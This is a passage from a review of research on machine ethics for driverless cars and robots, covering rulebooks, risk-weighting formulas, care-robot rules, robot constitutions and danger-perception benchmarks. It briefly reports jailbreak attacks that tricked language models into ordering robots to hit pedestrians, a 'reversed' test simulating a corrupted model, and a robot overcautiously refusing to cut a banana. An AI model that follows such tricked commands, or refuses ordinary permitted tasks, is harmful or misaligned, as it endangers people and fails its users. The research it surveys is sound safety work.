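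Engineers can instead train a car on recordings of human driving. The car then picks up unwritten local customs, such as passing the van when the road ahead is clear. Jian and colleagues think this kind of training is the main reason driverless cars break traffic law, because the cars learn the law only indirectly, from drivers who don't always follow it. That explanation is plausible for speeding but less convincing for one of their own examples, a Baidu robotaxi that stopped inside a junction and caused long queues, since few local drivers would have done that.

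Speeding is the hardest case for both policies. When other drivers exceed the limit, a car that obeys it may provoke risky overtaking, but keeping pace means continually breaking the law. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018) describes a compromise, put out for comment by Britain's Law Commission, that would let automated cars exceed the limit by about as much as police usually tolerate. The police guideline is 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. A car has 36% more kinetic energy at 35 mph than at 30 mph, and anyone it hits has not agreed to the tolerance. Publishing the allowance would probably also make the higher speed normal.

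D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the answer that Gerdes and the Ford engineers reached. They put a duty of care to every road user first, avoiding harm second and the traffic code third. A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. A car may break an explicit traffic rule only if:

- a collision is about to happen;
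- the car can't avoid it lawfully;
- obeying the rule would do more harm than breaking it;
- breaking the rule does not breach the duty of care to anyone else.

The car must also expect to be back within the rules, or safely stopped, by the end of the manoeuvre.

These conditions follow the legal defence of necessity. In Florida, a driver who broke the law must show that the danger was real and imminent, that she had no reasonable alternative, and that she prevented more harm than she caused. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a Californian judge wrote that citizens need not "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The defence does not cover routine speeding, so D'Amato and colleagues would keep the car to the speed limit. They want a company that thinks a limit is pointless to raise it with the regulator.

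The conditions work well when a car on a road with a double yellow line can't stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out in front of it. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line, passes her and returns. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit her. The oncoming driver had no part in the emergency, and the car may not save the pedestrian by harming someone else.

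This restriction is easy to defend if swerving would cause a head-on crash, but harder if it would only scrape the other car's door. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however slight, so their car would hit the pedestrian at 40 kilometres an hour to avoid the scrape. They treat collisions this way because they doubt that any car can reliably predict how badly a crash will injure people. But a car does not need a very precise prediction to distinguish a pedestrian's broken pelvis from a dented door.

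The car has more discretion where the law itself calls for judgement. If the code allows drivers to cross the line to pass an "obstruction", D'Amato and colleagues would let the car treat a double-parked van as one and go round it when reasonably safe. The car may cross a solid line for an ambulance approaching from behind only if the traffic code allows it, because no collision is about to happen. Under Britain's Highway Code, for instance, drivers should let emergency vehicles pass while still complying with traffic signs.

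| Situation | Strict obedience | Copying local drivers | Exceptions under a duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van blocks the lane, solid line | Waits, unless the code allows passing | Usually passes | Passes if the code allows for obstructions and the way is clear |
| Ambulance behind, solid line | Follows the code | Usually crosses | Follows the code |
| Traffic is 10 miles an hour over the limit | Keeps to the limit | Speeds | Keeps to the limit |
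| Pedestrian steps out, other lane empty | Brakes in its lane | Probably swerves | Crosses the line and returns |
| Pedestrian steps out, car coming | Brakes in its lane | Hard to predict | Brakes in its lane |

A human driver can also break a rule and explain herself afterwards. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) simulated vehicles under the Highway Code's rules on junctions, which they turned into statements that a computer can process. Monitoring programs record possible violations, so that a later check can separate the punishable ones from those that fall under an exception. But a review after the event can't replace the list of exceptions because, as Sartor and colleagues point out, a manufacturer has to fix the car's general behaviour when it builds the car. The review could still show which exceptions are missing from the list.

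### Ranking the rules

Traffic law already ranks many of its rules. In the Netherlands, a police officer's instruction overrides a traffic sign, a temporary sign overrides a permanent one, and a sign overrides the general rules of the road. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the driverless-car company nuTonomy ranked rules in its software.

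A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule scores every possible course of events by how badly it breaks that rule, and full compliance scores zero. For a speed limit, the score can be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit multiplied by how far it exceeds the limit. For a collision with a person, it can be the energy that the crash transfers to the person's body. A car that has to break a rule should still break it as little as possible, and a yes-or-no score would not distinguish between exceeding the speed limit slightly and exceeding it by a lot.

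A car with a complete ranking of its rules chooses between two paths by the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. Suppose a parked lorry narrows the lane. The car can stay in its lane and pass with a gap of 40 centimetres, or cross the line and leave a metre. It crosses the line if keeping a safe gap ranks above keeping in lane, and stays in its lane if the order is reversed. Censi and colleagues ran a similar test with the planning software for nuTonomy's research car, and swapping the two rules changed the path in the same way.

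A rulebook need not rank every pair of rules. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), one rule can outrank another, the two can be equal, or they can be unranked. If a government left the safe-gap and lane rules unranked, both paths past the lorry would be acceptable and each manufacturer could choose either.

That makes rulebooks a promising form for a shared framework. Countries could agree on a short common rulebook, and each country and company could extend it. Censi and colleagues proved that such extensions never reverse a preference the common rulebook has settled, provided that they only rank rules it left unranked, merge rules of equal rank in a suitable way, or add new rules at the bottom. A country would therefore lose the guarantee if it ranked a local rule about school buses above the common rule on keeping in lane.

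NuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. The only ranking they considered beyond dispute was that human safety comes first. They thought the other important rankings should be set by national or global regulations after public debate, not by engineers.

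One of their experiments shows how ranking collisions by fault can change what a car does. The planning software was given false input showing two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The one in the car's own lane was on the wrong side of the road. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and needed about 13 metres to stop with the braking it was allowed. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the other lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that would be its own fault counted as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side at a higher speed.

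D'Amato and colleagues would also keep the car in its lane, to protect the driver who had done nothing wrong. But ranking crashes by fault also protects the company from lawsuits, and a strict ranking puts no limit on the harm the car would accept to avoid blame. The car would accept a deadly crash caused by someone else to avoid a light bump that would be its own fault.

Strict rankings can also produce silly results in ordinary traffic. Suppose the rule to keep a one-metre gap ranks above the rule to stay in lane. If the car could pass the lorry at 98 centimetres without leaving its lane, it would still cross the line to gain 2 centimetres. Engineers can prevent this by ranking the two rules equally and adding up their weighted scores, but somebody then has to decide how many centimetres of gap are worth a metre of driving over the line.

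### A siren behind a solid line

Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) tried another way of handling the ambulance in *Normative active inference*. Their software uses active inference, a theory from the life sciences in which an agent chooses the actions it expects to lead to the observations it prefers. In their model, a legal duty changes which preferences apply in a given context.

The simulated car starts in the left lane and, at a decision point, can stay there or cross into the right lane. It always has a preference against being honked at, and other drivers honk whenever it crosses a solid line. Its preference for the right lane is mild in normal traffic but much stronger when it believes there is an emergency.

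Constant and colleagues tested seven combinations of solid, dashed and changing lines, with and without a siren. With a solid line and no siren, the car stayed in its lane. If the line later became dashed, the car waited until then to cross. With a siren, it crossed the solid line despite the honking.

The car treated the siren as uncertain evidence of an emergency, which is sensible because an ambulance in the next street sounds much the same. Its initial probability of an emergency was one in eight. The assumed probability of hearing a siren was seven in eight during an emergency and one in eight otherwise. By Bayes' rule, hearing the siren once raises the probability of an emergency to one in two, and hearing it again raises it to seven in eight.

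The researchers set the preferences by hand to illustrate the method, so the simulation shows that the mechanism works but provides no evidence that these are the right values. The model handles only this one task and does not learn from experience. It also leaves out the main reason for caution, the risk of a collision, because the right lane is always empty and the only penalty for crossing a solid line is noise. On a real road the line may be there because drivers can't see round a bend, and a car would need a rule against collisions that ranks above responding to the siren.

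### A patient who refuses medicine

When a user refuses the tablets her care robot offers, respecting her choice can conflict with preventing harm. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) studies this case and distinguishes critical from non-critical medicine, because the urgency of the dose can change what the robot should do.

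In Townsend and colleagues' approach, people make the moral choice in advance and the robot only carries it out. The researchers first map the decision on a "decision ladder", a diagram from psychology that shows the stages of a decision and the information people need at each one. Users, carers and other stakeholders supply the content. The researchers ask them to choose as if behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they will be the nurse, the daughter or the patient. The researchers then write the result as a rule with defeaters, or exceptions. The method records what responsible people would choose, but its designers do not claim that this makes the choice morally right.

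A rule of this kind might make the robot accept a user's refusal to take a tablet by default. If the tablet is a vitamin, the robot offers it once more an hour later and makes a note. If it is a drug that the user can't safely miss, the defeater overrides the default, and the robot asks why she is refusing, explains the danger and tells a nurse within 15 minutes.

The rule does not let the robot force her, and public opinion seems to support that limit. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments with 2,150 people, in which a doctor orders a nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, to medicate an unwilling patient by force. People accepted forced medication less from the robot than from the human, and they preferred nurses of both kinds who respected the patient's refusal. The results held regardless of whether the nurse seemed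 competent, whether the patient survived, and whether the supervision was fully automated.

The participants judged a story as onlookers, and they might think differently if the patient were their own father. Laakasuo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which judgements varied with how ill the patient was and with what the robot did, from repeating a request to giving medicine by force. Still, the evidence gives designers good reason to rule out giving any drug by force. They should also rule out hiding tablets in food, which overrides a patient's refusal just as completely and deceives them too.

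If force and deception are ruled out, the conflict becomes much smaller, and the robot has to decide how often to ask and how soon to tell someone. Telling a nurse reduces the user's privacy, but the user still decides whether to swallow the tablet. The nurse can also judge whether the user understands her refusal. A woman who is confused by an infection and believes the tablets are poison needs a different response from one who has read the leaflet and dislikes the side effects, and a robot may not be able to tell the two women apart.

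Suppose the robots in 200 homes report every refusal to one nurse as a precaution. If each user refuses a non-critical tablet once a week and a critical one once every 200 days, the nurse would get about 30 reports a day, only one of them about a critical dose, and might soon stop reading them carefully. So a robot needs to distinguish critical from non-critical medicine even if nobody minds the loss of privacy.

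That distinction changes over time. With some drugs, one missed dose does little harm but several in a row are dangerous. The robot therefore has to count refusals, and a doctor has to set the number at which the drug becomes critical for this patient. The patient should know that number. If she knows that a third refusal will prompt a call from the nurse, she can take the tablet, argue with the doctor or accept the call.

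### Dividing a risk between people

The woman who refuses her tablets mainly risks her own health, whereas a car often has to move risk from one person to another, and neither may have had any say. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents software that makes explicit how the car divides risk between people.

The planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and estimates the risk each path poses to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It leaves out age, sex and other personal characteristics.

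Next, the planner sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, as long as a better path exists. For example, it stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would be too dangerous. The maximum can't be zero, because a car that accepted no risk at all would never move. From the remaining paths, the planner chooses the one with the lowest cost, which includes delay and discomfort as well as risk. If every path is too dangerous, only risk counts. The risk part of the cost is:

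risk cost = b × average risk + e × inequality + m × worst harm − b × responsibility

The letters b, e and m are weights that people must choose. Each term stands for an ethical principle:

- **Average risk** is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of people. Keeping it low is the utilitarian part of the formula.
- **Inequality** is the average difference in risk between any two people, so the cost rises if one person carries most of the danger.
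- **Worst harm** is the greatest harm that any possible collision would do, however unlikely it is. Geisslinger and colleagues take this from Rawls's concern for the worst-off. They soften it by raising the harm to a power of 1 or more, which shrinks any figure below 1.
- **Responsibility** reduces the weight of risks to people who help to create them. Someone who breaks a traffic rule loses some protection, though never all of it. People in motor vehicles lose a little simply because heavy vehicles endanger others.

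As printed, the formula divides the average-risk term by the number of people, but not the responsibility term. With two people, the sum of the first and last terms would therefore fall as the risk rose for anyone with a responsibility score above one half, which is the opposite of what Geisslinger and colleagues intend. Dividing both terms by the number of people solves this. The researchers acknowledge a deeper problem, that a car can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

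Geisslinger and colleagues compared the planner with a selfish one that considered only the risk to the car itself, running both in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes. They used equal weights for the ethical planner and left out its responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner greatly reduced the risk to people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to the car stayed similar. The accident results were less clear, since the two planners did about the same total harm to some of the people outside the car. The researchers attribute this to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

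### Choosing the weight

The effect of the weights is easier to see with a simpler cost function, which adds everyone's risks together and then adds w times the worst individual risk. Suppose a car has two ways to pass a wobbling cyclist on a narrow road. Manoeuvre A gives the cyclist a 4% risk of injury and the passenger a 1% risk. Manoeuvre B moves the car towards a wall, which lowers the cyclist's risk to 2.5% and raises the passenger's to 3.5%.

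| | Total risk | Worst risk | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 2 | Cost if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre A | 5 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Manoeuvre B | 6 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 13 | 16.5 |

The car chooses A if the weight w is below 2 and B if it is above 2. Crash data cannot determine which choice is right. In 1,000 such situations, A would injure about 50 people, 40 of them cyclists, and B about 60, 25 of them cyclists. Setting w above 2 means accepting ten more injuries so that nobody faces a risk above 3.5%. A citizens' panel could discuss that trade-off without seeing a formula.

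With w at zero, the car minimises total risk, as the planner does in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023). This matches Harsanyi's view of how people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a rule at the other extreme, based on Rawls. His car would find the lowest chance of survival that anyone faces under each option, then choose the option where that lowest chance is highest. Applied to these injury risks, the rule selects B, as would any very large value of w.

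Leben's rule protects individuals from being sacrificed to reduce total harm, but it ignores how many people face a risk. Suppose a driverless bus with 40 passengers must expose either one cyclist to a 3.5% risk of injury or every passenger to a 3.4% risk. The rule selects the second option because 3.4 is lower than 3.5. That option injures 1.36 people on average, compared with 0.035 for the first. Few people would accept this, even among those who would choose B in the first example.

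Most planners therefore mix the principles. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) reuses average risk, inequality and worst harm, each with its own weight, and compares this "ethical" mode with a "selfish" one that counts only the risk to the car. In the cyclist example, average risk is 2.5 for A and 3 for B, but the gap between the two people is 3 for A and only 1 for B. If these two terms have equal weight, B has the lower total, 4 against 5.5, even without a term for worst harm.

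Someone could also favour B because the cyclist did not bring a two-tonne vehicle onto the road. If the car counts only 60% of the passenger's risk, A and B are equal even when w is zero, and any lower percentage favours B. This may be unfair to a passenger who took a robotaxi because she can't drive or cycle.

Outsiders can't easily tell which principle a company has used. A car that minimises total risk chooses A, but so does one that puts its passenger first, because A is also safer for the passenger. A regulator would need to see the formula or many other manoeuvres to tell the two apart.

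Errors in the risk estimates can matter as much as the weight. If the cyclist's true risk under A is 4.5% instead of the estimated 4%, the choice should change at a weight of 0.5 instead of 2. A company that set the weight at 1 after long public discussion would then choose the wrong manoeuvre by its own standard.

Courts have sometimes excused drivers who protected themselves. The Dutch Supreme Court held that a driver who swerved at night to avoid a roe deer and hit another car could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious harm to himself. An engineer setting w does so months in advance and is under no such pressure. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to a "social consensus" among all road users, and think that different countries might want different values. Germany's rules on unavoidable accidents narrow the choice, for instance by forbidding a car to weigh people by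 age or sex, but they do not set w.

### Are these dilemmas too rare to matter?

Many engineers think people pay far too much attention to such choices. D'Amato and colleagues expect that emergencies in which duties conflict will be extremely rare for well-designed cars. Better sensors and earlier braking reduce the risk to both the cyclist and the passenger, so a company with a limited budget would probably prevent more injuries by improving sensors and braking than by refining w.

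This is a good argument against designing cars around crashes in which somebody must die, but cars still have to divide risk whenever they move. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to oncoming traffic. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, counts the distance a car keeps from other road users among the decisions that determine a fair distribution of risk.

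Suppose a fleet passes cyclists 10 million times a month. With a gap of one metre, each pass has a 4 in 10 million chance of injuring the cyclist and a 1 in 10 million chance of injuring someone in a car. With a gap of 1.5 metres, the chances are 2.5 and 3.5 in 10 million. These are the risks of manoeuvres A and B divided by 100,000, so the choice still changes at a weight of 2. No single pass looks like a dilemma, but on average the smaller gap leads to four injured cyclists and one injured car occupant a month, and the larger gap leads to 2.5 injured cyclists and 3.5 injured car occupants.

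The approach of D'Amato and colleagues also requires this choice. They turn the duty of care into a minimum distance from each road user, which can depend on speed, weather and whether the other person is in a vehicle. Whoever sets that distance for cyclists also decides how close the car may come to oncoming traffic. If the company published its risk estimates for both distances, anyone could work out from the distance it chose whether it had in effect set w above or below 2.

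## Building the rules into a machine and testing it

Once a company has settled its rules, exceptions and weights, it has to make a machine follow them. Engineers can write the rules in formal logic and use them to limit the machine's planner. They can also give the rules in ordinary language to the AI model that directs the machine, or let the machine learn norms from what people say and do. These methods differ in how easily an outsider can check why the machine acted as it did, how well they cover situations nobody listed, and how much work it takes to adapt the machine to another place.

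### Formal rules that limit the planner

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested formal rules on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a board of nine cells. The cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite one. The direct route always crosses the centre cell, which is forbidden.

A coloured sign adds further rules. When it turns yellow, the robot must first take the cube to a yellow cell, much as a visitor reports to reception. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the robot may cross. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the robot must stop.

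The researchers wrote these rules in defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for duties, bans and permissions in which one rule can override another. For example, the permission that comes with the green sign overrides the ban on the centre cell. Unlike a plain list of bans, the logic also allows repair duties, which set out what the robot must do after it has broken a rule. If the cube is in the centre without permission, the robot has to move it to the nearest lawful cell.

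The robot checks each push before making it. A learned model predicts from the camera image where the cube will end up, and small programs called probes turn that prediction into a position. The planner then discards any push that would put the cube somewhere unlawful.

Each version of the robot made 400 runs. Without rules, it reached its goal almost every time, but only about 11% of its runs were lawful. With rules, 64.7% of its runs were lawful and 66.2% reached the goal. These two figures are close because a robot that broke the ban on the centre cell usually got a red sign and had to stop. Another version treated each violation as a penalty equal to half a cell of progress, much like the "AI henchman" that weighs legal penalties against profit. It reached its goal in 95.8% of runs but obeyed the ban in only 44.8%.

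Most of the remaining violations came from errors in perception and prediction. When Waldner and colleagues gave the robot the cube's exact position from the simulator, 93% of runs were lawful. The cube is 9 centimetres wide and each cell about 13, so a centred cube has only about 2 centimetres to spare on each side. The average error was 3.1 centimetres, and 1% of errors were larger than 19 centimetres.

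A safety margin helped a great deal. When the robot treated the cube as 4 centimetres larger on every side, 88.7% of runs were lawful and the robot reached its goal more often. But no margin can cover the largest errors, because adding 19 centimetres to each side would make the cube wider than the whole board.

Perception errors also made the robot infer repair duties it did not have. It concluded 129 times that it had to take the cube out of the centre, but in 68 of those cases the cube was somewhere else. A care robot with the same fault might interrupt a meal because it wrongly inferred that it was in a bathroom and had to leave.

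The method's main advantage is that outsiders can audit it. The software logs the rule behind each decision, the facts used and the conclusion, so an investigator can tell a mistaken fact from a mistaken inference. The planner took 12.5 seconds per push, which is far too slow for a robot that has to catch a falling cup. The rules did not cause this delay, since the legal reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision.

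Formal rules are also easy to change. In a further experiment, the researchers added a rule midway through each run requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre when the rule was added in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of those the change had just made that position unlawful. The robot moved the cube to a lawful cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. A car crossing a border could load new rules in the same way, without retraining.

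### One ban, four readings

An engineer has to decide what the ban on the centre cell covers, even though the rule looks very clear. It could apply to the cube's centre point or to every part of the cube, and either throughout a push or only when the cube is at rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs under each reading.

| Reading of the ban | Runs that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Centre point, at rest | 97.8% |
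| Centre point, along the whole path | 94.8% |
| Any part of the cube, at rest | 83.3% |
| Any part of the cube, along the whole path | 65.5% |

The strictest and loosest readings differ by 32.3 percentage points. The choice between centre point and whole cube alone accounts for up to 29.3 points, slightly more than the robot gained from perfect perception. The researchers did not rerun the experiment for each reading, so the table does not show how a robot designed for the loosest one would behave, though it would probably take more shortcuts.

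The same problem would arise on a street. Suppose a town bans delivery robots from its cycle lane, and a robot waits at the kerb with its lid hanging 10 centimetres over the line. A company that tracks only the robot's centre point would record no violation, even though a cyclist could hit the lid. With results like those in the table, the company could report 95% compliance and the town 66% from the same logs.

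Waldner and colleagues propose that every rule should come with the measurable definition its drafters had in mind. This seems essential for a shared framework, because without it manufacturers could adopt the same wording, translate it into the same logic and still build robots that behave differently at the kerb.

### Enforcing rules on a care robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* applies a similar idea to SLEEC rules, the precise rules with exceptions that lawyers, carers and engineers write together. The example is a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes through exercise and meals at a rehabilitation centre. Under one of its nine rules, when a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why the patient can't eat yet. If the patient's blood sugar is low, it instead brings an approved snack and informs the nurse.

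A separate program enforces the rules. It turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the room is too warm", works out which duties apply and sends the robot tasks that override its current plan. Because the rules are separate from the rest of the software, the centre can replace them while the robot is working.

The researchers generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the program chose the right response every time. The average delay was 76 milliseconds. Checking time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but sets of about 300 clauses still took less than a third of a second.

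This is strong evidence that the program applies its rules correctly, but it says little about how the robot would treat patients. The test supplied the conditions directly, so the robot could not mistake a resting patient for a sleeping one. The correct answers were derived from the rules, so a program that followed a bad rule would also have scored 100%. The researchers demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid, which could not yet apply the rules' time limits. They consulted four academic experts on the rules but no patients.

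The general weakness of formal rules is that they may not cover every situation. If no rule mentions a visitor who faints, the program does nothing about her, and the robot's ordinary software has to respond.

### Constitutions in ordinary language

In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were written in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. Engineers can now put a robot constitution at the start of a model's instructions and ask the model whether a proposed action violates it.

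In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind wanted to know which constitutions work best, so they built a test of semantic safety called the ASIMOV benchmark. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that a robot can foresee only by understanding the situation, such as serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

The researchers could not stage dangerous scenes with real people, so they generated images of them. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. A language model suggested a way to make each scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The language model then wrote several contexts for each picture, with good and bad instructions for each context. For example, cutting a table leg with the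 chainsaw is fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. Other questions came from injury reports by about 100 American hospitals and from ethical dilemmas, some based on science fiction. People then judged which instructions were undesirable.

The same process produced rules. Given the chainsaw picture, the model wrote that it should never point a running chainsaw at a living being. The software built a constitution from thousands of these rules, adding a rule only if it covered something new and did not conflict with those already included.

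A language model then amended the rules automatically. It invented a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrote the rule to handle it, and repeated this until it found no more such cases. Asimov's First Law, for instance, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because the first cut injures the patient, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

The researchers tested each of 339 constitutions on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both in ordinary conditions and after telling the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution strictly. The reversed test simulates a robot whose underlying model has been corrupted. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched people's judgements.

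| Constitution | Ordinary | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Asimov's laws after ten amendments | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

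The 128-rule constitution had the best average score, 84.3%. In ordinary conditions, though, it scored only about 4 points higher than no constitution and slightly lower than a two-line one. The 128-rule constitution's main advantage was in the reversed test. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" requires the same behavior whether or not the model is corrupted, whereas what a short appeal to goodness requires depends on what the model classes as good.

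Amending the rules often helped. Five rounds raised the average score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%. But ten rounds made Asimov's laws worse, so a company can't assume that more amendments mean better rules. The process also produces long texts. The winning constitution has about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, which is too long to expect a patient's family to read before accepting a robot. The 32 amended science-fiction rules scored within 2 points of it at one twenty-fourth of the length.

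Sermanet and colleagues also tested a separate "safety brain" that checks commands from the robot's main model. They used seven driving cases in which other researchers had tricked language models into giving robots dangerous commands, such as hitting a pedestrian or ignoring a stop sign. With several constitutions, the checker judged every command correctly. It also did so without a constitution, once the team had told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. Seven cases are too few to rank the constitutions, but they suggest that a second model is worth having even without a constitution.

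### Why the constitution's authors would not make it universal

Constitutions are easier to read than formal logic, and they cover more situations because the model can apply a general rule to cases its writers did not foresee. This flexibility also makes the model's behaviour harder to predict. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the banana refusal as a failure of common sense and the egg objection as a moral question on which people disagree.

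The model's output can include the rule it applied and a reason for the decision, which helps an auditor. But the same model generates that explanation, and it may not describe what produced the decision. A log from a formal rule program is better evidence because that program can't reach a conclusion without using the rule recorded in the log.

A constitution also doesn't settle who may change it. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, point out that a homeowner's ban, a guest's request and a warning label can all reach a robot as language, and most current models don't distinguish them by authority. If the owner has banned the robot from a bedroom and a guest asks it to fetch a coat from there, the robot should treat the guest's words as a request, not as a change to the rule. Tsai and colleagues think putting the ban at the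 start of the model's instructions isn't enough to ensure this.

Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend a universal constitution, because rules have to fit different laws, cultures and workplaces. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever a person comes near, but a hospital robot that did so would be useless. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes but might make sense in a clinic. The researchers expect people to edit a generated constitution for each setting.

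They do leave room for a shared core of rules that win very high agreement everywhere, to which each place could add its own. They also argue that a shared constitution would give different companies' models a common standard, even if some models knew less about safety than others. But nobody can identify the shared rules from this benchmark, because collecting judgements from many countries and groups was outside the project's scope.

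### Testing whether models see danger

A constitution doesn't help if the model fails to recognise a danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0 to test whether models recognise dangers. It contains 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 pictures that come with limits on what a particular robot can do.

The leading models of September 2025 did well on text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely type of injury in 92.3% of scenarios on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, where the best score was 74%. On video, GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. This is worrying because a robot in a kitchen relies on camera images, not a written description.

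Each model also had to name the last moment in each video at which someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by less than 0.75 seconds on average, and in 56% of the videos it was within half a second of the human raters. If a robot grabs for a toddler on a stool half a second too late, the toddler will fall even though the robot recognised the danger.

The models did worst with pictures. In one task, a robot can lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and up to 20 with both, and the model has to point to the objects that fit these limits. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75% across the models. In the best models, the most common mistakes were about the shape and type of the robot's gripper.

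Some of this is easy to improve. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 extra examples of listing every object, checking each one against the limit and then answering. It broke fewer limits than any of the major models. They also checked that it still pointed to objects about as accurately as before, because a robot could avoid breaking limits by refusing to pick up anything. Smaller models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem because a robot often needs a small, fast model on board.

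These models are now several generations old. *ARC* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026, along with another evaluation, ASIMOV-Agentic. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes the release's reasoning model as the company's safest, with significant gains in following safety instructions and in a test of human proximity. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists video and audio among the model's inputs. The model can use raw video instead of still pictures to detect a spill or a slipping object, which addresses one weakness of the 2025 models.

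*ARC* argues that such tests are necessary but not sufficient, because they examine a model under test conditions and don't certify a particular robot at a particular site. Suppose a model passes with an arm that can lift 10 kilograms, and a care home installs it in a robot that can lift 5. The result doesn't show whether the weaker robot will drop a full laundry basket on a resident's foot. Models also change quickly, so a care home that updates its robot needs new tests. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a successor model in November, less than four months after the July release.

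### Norms learned from people

Much of ordinary good conduct is not written in any rule book. People know without being told that they should lower their voices in a library and not stand too close to a stranger at a cash machine. The psychologist Bertram Malle, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues have studied how a robot could learn such norms from people.

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments showing that the norms people hold in mind depend heavily on the setting. The researchers then designed a learning program that ties each norm to its setting and records how uncertain the evidence is. The program uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which gives a claim a range instead of a single probability. The bottom of the range is the support for the claim, and the top is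 one minus the support against it.

Suppose a robot new to a care home asks 20 residents whether it is wrong to enter a bedroom without knocking. If 14 say yes, 2 say no and 4 aren't sure, the probability that it is wrong ranges from 0.7 to 0.9. If 10 say yes and 10 say no, the range shrinks to 0.5, because the residents are divided but none is unsure. If all 20 are unsure, the range runs from 0 to 1. A single probability of 0.5 could describe both of the last two cases, but the robot should respond differently to them. When residents disagree, it could ask each of them what they prefer, and when nobody has a view, it could ask the staff or just knock.

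This approach adapts to local customs better than the others because the robot learns from the people it will live among. It can also pick up norms that no committee would think to write down. But it can copy people's lapses, as a car trained on recordings of human drivers can. If hurried staff enter 70 of 100 rooms without knocking, a robot that learns from their conduct will treat knocking as optional, even if nearly every resident would disagree. Learning from people's judgements avoids this, but then the robot has to ask for them, and the residents most patient with its questions may decide the customs for everyone.

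People may also want robots to follow different norms from humans, so a robot that copies human conduct may not do what they expect. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, asked people to judge either a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more than the human for not making it.

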